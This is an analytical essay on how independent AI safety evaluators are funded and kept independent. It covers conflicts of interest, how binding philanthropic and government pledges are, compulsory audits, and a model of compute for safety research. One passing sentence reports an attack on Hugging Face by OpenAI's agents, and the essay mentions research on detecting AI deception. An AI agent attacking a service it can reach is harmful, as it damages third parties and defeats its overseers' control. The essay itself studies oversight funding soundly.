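More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It was published on 18 September, before the terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI's four agreements were public. The Forum's members are evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in the terms. Four of the letter's five conditions compare with the agreements as follows.

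| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have no significant other business with the developer, and their pay does not depend on their findings | METR takes no payment; Accenture has other business with Anthropic | METR takes no payment; Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| Several evaluators cover different risks | METR has the fullest access; SecureBio and Faculty have more limited roles | Four organisations with different subjects |
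| Evaluators publish freely, apart from temporary, narrowly limited removals | METR can; evaluators in the lowest tier need approval | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but needs confirmation or other evidence for what employees tell it |
| Evaluators have the same access as senior risk staff, except to customers' and other outsiders' data | Close for METR, but it cannot normally see model architecture | Selected models and records, with limits on talking to staff |

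The remaining condition is protection from retaliation. The Forum wants safeguards against lawsuits and funding that would continue even if an evaluator's conclusions embarrassed the developer. METR's donors can provide the money but not the access. If Anthropic ended the agreement after a hostile report, METR could still pay its six employees, but they would have nothing to inspect. A legal right of access, or a contract that a developer could not end early, would protect against this.

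According to Clubic's summary, Anthropic requires evaluators to have technical expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. They also cannot own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic still decides who meets these requirements, and OpenAI likewise selected its own assessors. In this respect, both arrangements resemble the old system in Gujarat, even where the developer pays no fee.

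### Donors with AI investments

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that philanthropic funding only moves this conflict of interest elsewhere. An evaluator that lives on donations does not need to please the company it evaluates, but billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluation organisations, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust safety research on oil companies if the money came from a charity whose donors had invested in BP and Shell.

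METR, for example, lists donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. As METR describes it, its ban on donations from developers' employees does not cover outside investors. This does not mean that Tallinn has tried to influence METR. Bak-Coleman objects to the structure of the funding and gives no example of an evaluator changing a result to suit a donor.

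If a donor owns $2 billion of shares in a developer and a damaging report lowers the price by 5 percent, the donor loses $100 million, which could be many times what it gives the evaluator. The donor might still prefer the truth, because an undetected problem could cost more later, or because it plans to give the shares away and cares more about preventing a catastrophe. But outsiders cannot easily tell which motive will guide the donor.

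Having several donors helps if their interests differ. An evaluator that gets 10 percent of its income from each of ten donors can survive losing one. But if all ten own shares in the same developer, a single report could upset them all, much as a single crash could make them all default on a funding backstop together. Money from governments, or from foundations with little invested in AI, therefore protects an evaluator's independence more than the same amount from another AI investor. METR already receives some such money, including support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. These funders also have their own interests, particularly if the evaluator is assessing whether a government's AI policy works.

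Staff who move between organisations create less visible ties. Bak-Coleman notes that Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds AI safety. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurer that employs Trout.

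Evaluators answer that industry experience is hard to do without. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. This is a persuasive explanation for a small, young field, but the conflicts remain. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel points out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate AI. Using them more would make the field less dependent on a few overlapping networks.

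METR also relies on disclosure. It says it mitigates conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports, which lets readers judge for themselves. In one report, it stated that some of the people involved had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of those companies' employees. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tells staff to imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and to ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks the evaluators' funding network would fail that test. Apollo Research has similar rules, and in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) it says it wants the field to model itself on larger, well-established industries.

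Rules about personal relationships and shareholdings are a sensible minimum. For a high-stakes assessment, a better safeguard would be a repeat by a second team with different funders and no recent staff in common with the first. Repeats would be expensive, but if each assessment cost $1 million, fully repeating one in five would raise the average cost by only $200,000.

### Creating demand by law

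A government can increase demand for evaluations without paying for them by making developers buy audits. If a law required five developers to each buy a $4 million audit every year, evaluators would earn $20 million a year. If they spent half on shared tools, they could repay the $20 million cost of the biological-risk suite in two years, ignoring interest. A supplier could borrow against that demand more easily than against a company's voluntary safety budget. Each developer would also know that its rivals had to pay.

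NPR reported around the end of September 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wants laws that require third-party evaluations and set how extensive they must be. He argues that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". NPR found no such law. The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them. The accompanying code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, a term that Charnock and colleagues criticise for leaving unclear what evaluators should receive.

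California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that it used very little outside help, so the law creates demand for evaluators only if customers, investors or journalists react badly to that disclosure. The Illinois bill SB 315 instead requires audits, which gives evaluators a market that does not depend on those reactions.

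But a law can create demand for audits without creating demand for accurate ones. Gujarat's old system required audits and set severe penalties on paper for dishonest auditors, yet it produced a market for cheap reports that made factories look compliant. An AI law that requires audits but lets developers choose their auditors strengthens evaluators as a group, because developers can no longer refuse to hire one. It does much less for an individual evaluator, whose client can still switch to a more lenient competitor next year.

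A law could reduce this pressure by having a public body assign auditors from an approved list and collect their fees from developers. The law could also set a minimum period for testing, guarantee access to staff and records, and pay for random repeat tests. These rules would put evaluators in a stronger position than the voluntary agreements do. They would also give the public body considerable power over which evaluators stay in business, so it would need to publish its reasons for approving or removing them.

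Legislators would have to allow time for evaluators to hire and train people. METR listed 25 technical staff in November 2026, and six of its employees work at Anthropic. Placing teams of that size at five developers would take 30 people. If every audit falls due before there are enough qualified people, regulators will have to grant extensions or accept less qualified auditors.

Compulsory audits would give evaluators a financial interest in more regulation, since each additional requirement means more work for them. They might also exclude the evaluators that are most careful about whose money they accept. METR's current policy bars it from accepting fees from developers, so a law requiring each developer to pay its auditor directly might rule it out. Paying the fees into a public pool would separate METR from the companies it assessed, but METR would still have to decide whether compulsory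 fees count as developer funding.

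## How binding are the commitments made so far?

METR can refuse money from AI companies because donors have promised to pay its staff. It can keep refusing only as long as those donors keep their promises, and funders can back out of some AI safety pledges much more easily than others. The largest sums promised by late 2026 were among the easiest to withdraw.

### A scale of firmness

The table orders promises by how hard the funder would find it to withdraw, starting with the easiest.

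| Form of promise | What a recipient can enforce | How the funder can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Nothing | Change its plans |
| Personal pledge | Usually nothing, unless the pledge names a charity | Keep the money |
| Conditional grant | Payment after meeting the condition | Dispute that the recipient met it, or use a termination clause |
| Signed contract | Payment or damages, through a court | Break the contract and pay damages, or go bankrupt |
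| Money held in trust | Payment from the trustee, under the trust's terms | Only as those terms allow |
| Appropriated public funds | Nothing until an agency signs a grant or contract | Persuade the legislature to pass another law |

American courts do not usually enforce a promise to make a gift, because the donor receives nothing in return. They have made exceptions for charities that spent money because they were counting on a pledge, and a few states enforce written charitable pledges even when the charity did not rely on them. But if a billionaire promises to give away most of a fortune without naming a charity, no charity can sue for the money.

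The recipient of a conditional grant at least knows what it has to do. American accounting rules treat a gift as conditional if the charity must meet some requirement to earn it and the donor owes nothing otherwise. The charity cannot count the money as income until it meets the requirement, so a $3 million grant that falls due only when a test suite passes its acceptance test starts out in the charity's accounts as zero.

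Anthropic's computing contracts are more binding than its promises to charity. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the computing power. Its promises to charity mostly leave open who will receive the money and when.

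Public money is at the bottom of the table because taking it back requires a new law. That protects the total amount but gives little protection to an individual researcher, who has no claim on an appropriation until an agency signs an agreement. A supplier with a contract backed by a trust fund, like the makers of the pneumococcal vaccine, has a much stronger claim.

A gift can also be final for the donor without helping any particular recipient. Many wealthy Americans give shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they later recommend grants. They get their tax deduction at once and cannot take the shares back, but US law sets no deadline for passing the money on to organisations that will use it.

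### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, led the team.

OpenAI did not publish the amount of compute it had secured, and its promise could be read in very different ways. If it had secured 100,000 chips, the team might have been due 20,000 of them for the full four years, or equally, one year's use of 20,000 chips spread over four years, which is 5,000 chips at a time. Because the promise covered only what OpenAI had already secured, the team's share would also have shrunk as the company's supply grew, falling from 20 percent to 2 percent if supply rose tenfold.

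Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported later that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Those sources were anonymous and some had probably left on bad terms, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account.

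The team could not enforce the promise. Its members were employees asking their own managers for equipment, and nobody outside the company could check how much they got. A usable promise would have stated how many chip-hours the team would get each quarter and let an outsider see the records.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund made firmer promises, to named recipients. The founders of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange launched it in February 2022, and its team hoped to give away up to $1 billion that year. By September it reported more than $160 million in grants and investments, a good part of it for AI safety. On 10 November the whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

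Organisations still waiting for their money had at best an unsecured claim, and would have to wait for payment alongside millions of FTX customers. Some had already hired people. Open Philanthropy and other donors offered emergency funding to some of these grantees, but no agreement required them to.

Grants that had already been paid were also at risk. American bankruptcy law lets the administrators of a failed company recover some payments it made before bankruptcy, including gifts made while it was insolvent. Effective Ventures, a group of charities connected with the effective altruism movement, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. The administrators also sought records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received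 $6.5 million.

Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an early investor in Anthropic through FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research. FTX's administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying customers and other creditors. The sale raised several times what the Future Fund had ever promised. A trust holding those shares for grantees from the start might have paid every grant in full, but only if it had received them while FTX was solvent and from an owner entitled to give them away.

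### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit that controls it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. The foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and what it called technical solutions to AI resilience, meaning ways of protecting society from the harms of advanced AI. It did not say how much would go to each or set a deadline for spending the money.

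In 2026 the foundation followed this with a $1 billion commitment while it built up its grant-making, Boston 25 News reports. At $1 billion a year, the full $25 billion would take 25 years to give out. Its first large set of grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, mostly for local services and AI literacy, with none for evaluation tools or safety research.

The $25 billion is a stated intention, but it is unusually well funded because the foundation already holds shares worth several times that amount. As a charity, the foundation cannot simply give those shares to private owners, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take it to court if it misuses charitable assets. But a university that never got the resilience grant it hoped for could not sue, and the foundation could spend far more on medicine than on AI safety without breaking its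 word.

### What Anthropic and its founders have promised

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values this at $112 billion, based on the November IPO price. The founders have not said which organisations will receive the money or by when. Dagens PS notes that the pledges are voluntary and revocable. They therefore count as a personal pledge as the table defines it, and by far the largest ever made by people with a professional interest in AI safety.

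The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund looks firmer because it involves actual shares. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its stock to the fund if stockholders approved. After the listing, UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reported that the fund had received nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each. It also reported that the fund would get another 2 percent of the company each time Anthropic's value rose 50 percent above its listing value. The first threshold is $124.50 a share, at which 2 percent would be worth about $42 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* says these top-ups are at the board's discretion.

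The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still decides what happens to the shares. A private foundation has to pay out at least 5 percent of its assets each year, which would be $4 billion on $80 billion. A limited liability company has no such duty and discloses less. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press (carried by Boston 25 News) that the announcement was more an intention to act later than an act in the present. Anthropic does have one financial reason to follow through, since it gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity.

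Anthropic has ruled out spending the fund on lobbying or political giving, but by October it had not published a timetable or rules for choosing recipients. It has named the effect of AI on workers as one possible focus. UA.News describes $200 million for research on that subject as the fund's first commitment, but Boston 25 News and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* treat the $200 million as a promise the company made before it announced the fund.

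The best-defined part of the package is Anthropic's matching of employees' gifts, in which about half the staff take part. Anthropic adds three shares for each share given by longer-serving employees and one for each share given by newer employees. It told investors that it had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September 2026. According to UA.News, TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could be about $53 billion. The match works much like a conditional grant, because Anthropic owes its part only when the employee gives.

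Employees also have a self-interested reason to keep their pledges, since pledging gives them some influence over the company. Mowshowitz describes a special class of Anthropic shares that carries votes on certain matters and goes to employees almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, though employees still choose which charities receive their donations.

### METR's $71 million

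On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The money is for measuring what AI systems can do on their own, testing the tools that companies use to monitor them, investigating incidents and assessing risk. METR does not name the donors in its announcement or say how many years the $71 million covers, how much it has received or what conditions apply.

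Those terms affect how safely METR can hire. If donors paid $20 million at once and promised the other $51 million in yearly instalments, METR could safely hire against the $20 million, but the rest would depend on whether it held signed agreements and on how solvent its donors remained. Grantees of the Future Fund also had commitments when its backer, FTX, collapsed. Still, $71 million is a small sum for donors of this kind, and METR has several of them.

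### Money assigned and money that might arrive

The next table separates money already assigned to shared safety infrastructure from money that could go there if its owners chose.

| Promise | Firmness | Known payments by late 2026 | Share for safety infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, $25 billion | Stated intention | $40.5 million in one round for community groups | Some, with no stated amount |
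| Anthropic's founders, about $112 billion | Personal pledge | No public total | No stated amount |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, about $80 billion | Shares in a company-owned entity | Shares transferred, no public grant total | No stated amount |
| Anthropic employees and match, about $76 billion | Pledges, with a conditional match | No public total | Employees decide |
| METR's donors, about $71 million | No public terms | No public total | All |
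| The UK's Alignment Project, £27 million | Grants | First 60 projects chosen | All |

The first four rows total roughly $293 billion, none of it reserved for AI safety work. If the owners paid out 5 percent a year and gave one fiftieth of that to shared infrastructure, which nobody has promised to do, the infrastructure would receive about $290 million a year. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) puts all current AI safety grants at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so even that small share would make a large difference.

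Other causes are strong competitors for the same fortunes. KSL's report describes global poverty and wild animal charities that are preparing for the money, and one founder plans a gift to a government savings scheme for children. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects many newly rich employees of AI companies to put money into politics, which might lead to better AI laws but would not fund test suites.

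There are also too few people to give the money away. Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and expects the total they give to pass $1 billion a year soon. Divided among 50 people, that would be $20 million each per year, so they would need to make larger grants or check each one less carefully. Paying for results could help if an acceptance test takes less work than judging many proposals, but that seems doubtful for a biological-risk evaluation suite.

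### How much depends on AI share prices

Much of the private funding comes from technology shares. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Many organisations got about 80 percent of their budget from it. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune began with shares in Facebook, now Meta, and who invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit so that they would not profit from it personally, according to KSL. The amount the non-profit can give still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

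The OpenAI Foundation is more exposed, since nearly all its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake was worth about $220 billion. The government institutes are the main funders whose budgets do not depend directly on AI shares, although a crash would also reduce tax revenue.

Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on what investors think those companies are worth. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. That figure is a projection for all causes, and nobody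 has committed the money.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 met half of that condition. Before the listing, a founder who wanted to give $1 billion in cash had to find a private buyer for their shares or wait for the company to arrange a sale. Now the shares have a public price every trading day. The money Anthropic raised by selling 980 million new shares belongs to the company and does not by itself pay for any of the pledges. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027.

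The totals can change quickly with the share price. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and later traded at around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That fall cut the combined value of the founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund by about $27 billion, nearly 400 times what METR had raised. Dagens PS reported that the price was below the original $83 by the following Tuesday.

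| Price per share | Founders' 80 percent | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| $111.50 (opening price) | $150 billion | $95 billion |
| $83 (original price) | $112 billion | $71 billion |
| $41.50 (half the original) | $56 billion | $35 billion |
| $16.60 (80 percent lower) | $22 billion | $14 billion |

Even the amount in the bottom row is far more than safety work now costs, so a crash would not necessarily leave the founders short of money for it. The danger is greater for a charity that has made plans around a particular gift. For example, an employee might intend to give 100,000 shares next spring, with a three-to-one match from Anthropic. At $99, the 400,000 shares are worth $39.6 million. Because the match is also in shares, the whole gift would be worth only $20 million at $50. A charity that had hired staff for a $39.6 million programme would have to dismiss about half of them.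 If the gift were promised in dollars, the donor would bear that risk instead, and is better able to absorb the loss.

### Would a crash come at the wrong time?

A crash would do the most harm if it cut funding just as the need for outside safety work rose. Developers short of cash might dismiss their own safety researchers and rush out products to reassure investors, leaving third-party evaluators with more to check and less money. But a crash could also slow AI development and so reduce the need for outside safety work. Dismissed researchers would be available to hire, and chips might be cheap.

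The answer depends on why share prices fell. Suppose a fund can normally spend $50 million a year, which is just enough to meet the need. It could hold AI shares or investments unrelated to AI.

| What happens | Spending needed | Fund in AI shares can pay | Diversified fund can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI booms and its shares double | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| Progress stalls and shares fall 70 percent | $25 million | $15 million | $50 million |
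| An AI disaster occurs and shares fall 70 percent | $100 million | $15 million | $50 million |

AI shares serve the fund best in a boom, when faster development creates more to test. In a 2017 paper, the economist Brigitte Roth Tran called this approach mission hedging and explained why a charity might sensibly invest in companies whose effects it is trying to counter. A fund held in AI shares falls $10 million short in a stall and $85 million short after a disaster, when governments and the public would most want answers from independent experts.

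Donors who expect a boom can justify holding some AI shares, but they need not expose researchers to the risk. They could sell enough shares to cover the grants they have already promised and hold the proceeds in cash or government bonds, though they would give up some possible growth. Neither the Future Fund's donors nor its grantees had such a reserve. A backstop from someone with unrelated assets would have served the same purpose.

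### Why governments struggle to bind future budgets

Governments can tax, so they are unlikely to run out of money as FTX did. But their promises are weak because one legislature generally cannot stop the next from changing its decisions. The US Congress votes on most agency budgets every year, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. US government contracts for later years therefore usually depend on future appropriations. In Britain, the Treasury plans departmental budgets several years ahead, but Parliament votes on the money annually and a new government can revise the plans.

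Politicians also get little credit for a purchase whose benefits come after they leave office, which is one reason advance market commitments are rare. Longer commitments are possible but unusual. The governments that back IFFIm's vaccine bonds, for example, have accepted binding obligations running to 2037.

A legislature can go further, as the United States Congress did with Project BioShield. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the government wanted drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Companies had little reason to make them, since the government would be almost the only customer and might lose interest. Congress responded by appropriating $5.6 billion in a single law for use from 2004 to 2013. The money went into a special reserve fund from which the government could promise to buy products still in development, so companies no longer had to guess whether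 each future budget would include their payment.

The reserve made it possible to promise purchases, but it did not guarantee that the products would work. The first large contract, for $877.5 million, went to VaxGen, a small company, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen would be paid mainly on delivery, so it had to finance the development itself. It had problems with the vaccine's stability, missed a deadline to begin a clinical trial, and lost the contract in December 2006 without supplying a dose. That month Congress passed a law that allowed more payment before delivery and set up an agency to fund development directly.

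Congress also took some of the money back. It moved $412 million of the reserve to other programmes in its 2009 budget and another $609 million in the 2010 budget, mostly for related work on medical countermeasures. When the ten years ended, lawmakers authorised $2.8 billion for the next five, an average of $560 million a year, but they returned to yearly appropriations and provided only $255 million in the first year. An authorisation sets a limit on what Congress may later choose to spend, so companies cannot borrow against it with much confidence.

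A more recent case shows that Congress can cancel an advance appropriation when political control changes. Congress had long funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025 it cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years. Congress could do the same to a BioShield-style reserve for AI evaluation until an agency had signed contracts. Even then, the US government normally keeps the right to end a contract for its own convenience. The supplier can recover its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected from the rest.

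### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has the strongest public budget in this field. The government gave its predecessor, a taskforce, £100 million of initial funding in 2023, and by 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year. Ten years at that rate would total £660 million, or roughly $880 million, which is less than a sixth of the original BioShield reserve. No law guarantees that the institute will last ten years, and its staff rely on ministers continuing to value it.

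The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of that. Researchers who have won a grant can count on their funding more than those hoping for a later round, because they have an agreement that names a sum. The project's money is also committed to alignment research, unlike the billions in Anthropic shares, because the project exists only to fund that work.

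The American counterpart is much smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in its 2024 budget. The Trump administration renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and Congress again set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2026 budget. Both amounts are ceilings, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, can spend less. At $200,000 a run, 50 runs of the biological-risk suite would use the whole $10 million, leaving nothing for salaries.

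Leicht describes a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would strengthen and fund CAISI. The bill would also override many state laws on AI development, so prominent AI safety groups campaigned against it. Leicht regrets their opposition but doubts that the bill would have passed without it. As in this case, public money for evaluation usually comes as part of a larger bargain, and people who want the money may reasonably object to the other terms.

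### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

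None of these reported terms commits the government or the companies to a sum of money. The accord creates no pool for shared tools and adds nothing to CAISI's budget. It could still lead to some spending, since the companies would have to pay their external auditors. But it would be unwise to lend to an evaluator on that basis, because each company could choose a cheaper auditor or drop the audit without breaking any law.

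## How much should be fixed before anyone knows which methods work?

Even money that a donor cannot take back may go to the wrong project. A supplier that has to hire staff and buy equipment wants fixed terms, while a funder that waits longer learns more about what to buy. Every option the funder keeps to change those terms makes the supplier's income less certain, so the supplier needs a higher price.

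For example, the $30 million test suite with a 75 percent chance of success needed a promised payment of at least $40 million. If there is also a 20 percent chance that the funder will switch to another product before delivery, the payment has to rise to at least $50 million, and if that chance is 50 percent, to at least $80 million.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a fund has $100 million for research on two methods of detecting deception by AI models. Exactly one of them works, and each is equally likely to be the one. If the fund splits the money evenly now, $50 million goes to the method that works. If it waits a year and learns which method works, it can spend all $100 million on that method. Waiting is better only if a dollar spent next year is worth more than half as much as a dollar spent now.

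That threshold depends on what the fund already knows and how much it will learn.

| Assumption | A dollar next year must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| The methods are equally likely to work, and waiting settles the question | 50 cents |
| The same, but the money earns 10 percent interest during the year | 45 cents |
| After a year, the fund picks the right method only 75 percent of the time | 67 cents |
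| One method is already 80 percent likely to be right, so the fund would put everything on it now | 80 cents |

The fund may also struggle to spend $100 million well on one method. If doubling the money improves the results by only 41 percent, waiting a year is better only if the delay reduces the value of the results by less than 29 percent.

An unspent dollar loses value over the year if developers settle the design of their next models before the research is finished, or if good researchers take other jobs in the meantime. It may gain value if better AI tools make the research cheaper.

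If every funder waits, however, nobody may do the research that would settle the question. The fund could instead spend $10 million on each method now and hold back $80 million for whichever one works. As before, this beats an even split if a later dollar is worth more than 50 cents, because all of the money held back goes to the working method instead of only half. If a later dollar is worth 80 cents, the working method gets the equivalent of $74 million today. Holding back the full $100 million would give it $80 million, but only if somebody else paid for the research that identified it.

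### A model of committing computing power early

The downside of committing early also depends on how much new information would change the decision. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates this for computing power. In the model, a regulator decides how one AI laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The laboratory then takes 18 months to get through the same stretch of AI progress that Gan also models with three racing laboratories.

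Gan again assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, with 25 percent as a milder case. The 5 percent for safety is also an assumption. Anthropic estimated that it used about 6 percent of its research computing for safety work in one week of 2026, but Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the danger at any moment is multiplied by e⁻ˢ. Knowledge gained early therefore reduces the danger in every later month. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts all later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so nearly tripling the share to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

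The regulator can reduce the services customers receive over the 18 months by at most 11.5 percent and delay any capability milestone by at most a year. Gan first assumes that the regulator knows how productive safety research is and compares rules that take the extra computing power from customers.

| Rule for the safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout (full speed) | 75.0% |
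| 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7% |
| Changes once | 52.1% |
| Can change between six stages | 51.1% |
| Can change between twelve stages | 51.0% |

The twelve-stage rule starts by putting more than a third of all computing power into safety research and returns that share to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, the rule lowers it to about 14 percent.

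Gan then makes the regulator choose constant shares before it knows which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In some, safety research is much less productive, or its lessons partly stop applying to stronger models. In others, safety work also makes AI more capable, or the danger continues after the 18 months. Gan tests 11,804 combinations of shares and picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best combination for a regulator that knew which description was true.

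In the ten cases where safety work does not advance capability, committing early leads to little regret, at most 0.15 percentage points with the same limit on lost services. The regulator can work out in advance how much service customers will lose under each combination, and the best choice hardly changes with the productivity of safety research. If customers can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end, the chosen rule gives safety 14.5 percent. The probability of catastrophe in the baseline case is then 58 percent, compared with 51 percent under the twelve-stage rule.

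In the other three cases, a unit of computing power spent on safety research advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. Customers then lose fewer services than the regulator allowed for, and if the regulator had known this, it would have put the difference into more safety research. The largest regret is 5.9 points. The regulator could eliminate this regret by finding out beforehand whether the spillover exists, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

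These figures come from a calibrated model of computing power, not from data on grants. The risk can be large even when the regret is small. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chosen rule leaves a 97 percent probability of catastrophe, and knowing this in advance would not have helped. The model also includes only one laboratory. In the companion model with three racing laboratories, Gan finds that giving safety a 25 percent share at every laboratory lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent.

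The regulator in Gan's model chooses how much to spend on safety research as a whole, whereas the $100 million fund has to choose between methods. The model therefore gives some support for fixing a total early and spending much of it early, but does not help in choosing a method. It also gives funders a reason to keep the right to change course if work they support turns out to speed up AI development.

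### Near and distant targets

A funder that pays for a result can let suppliers choose the method, provided the funder can describe the result. The Center for Global Development's *Design choices*, a chapter of the 2005 proposal for vaccine AMCs, recommends specifying outputs instead of inputs. For example, a malaria contract might set a minimum period of protection against severe disease, but should not require a vaccine that attacks the parasite at a particular stage of its life cycle.

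How much detail a funder should fix in advance depends on how close the product is to market. Kremer and colleagues point out that when a vaccine is far from market, researchers know much more than funders about whether an idea is likely to succeed. Once the vaccine is in late-stage trials, published results narrow that gap, but the manufacturer may know more than the funder about production costs. A funder is therefore more likely to get the specification wrong for a distant product and the price wrong for a near one.

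In AI safety, the proposed system for locating chips is a fairly near target, the biological-risk test suite is further away, and a solution to alignment is very distant. A detailed specification is premature if experts who favour different methods could not agree on whether a result met it, or if the funder expects to change the requirements before anyone can deliver.

The 2005 proposal uses two contracts for early-stage vaccines. Any company can sign the first, which requires little of the company but obliges the sponsors to sign the second with anyone who delivers a qualifying vaccine. The second guarantees the price and is attached to the first, so companies can read its terms before they invest. For late-stage vaccines, sponsors can go straight to the second contract.

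The Center for Global Development also recommends guaranteeing each supplier a price but not a quantity, so that countries can switch to a better vaccine if one appears. An AI fund could subsidise runs of any accepted test suite and let independent evaluators choose which to use. Each supplier would know its price per run but not how many runs it would sell.

Near targets are easier to specify but attract more lobbying over the specification. To counter this lobbying, Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design advance market commitments (AMCs) for different products and then compete for the money.

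Funders can publish priorities for research that is too distant to specify. In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 areas of technical AI safety research and marked its favourites and those where it would be hardest to persuade. Applicants could see what the funder wanted, but the list did not entitle any of them to funding.

### How quickly a test loses its use

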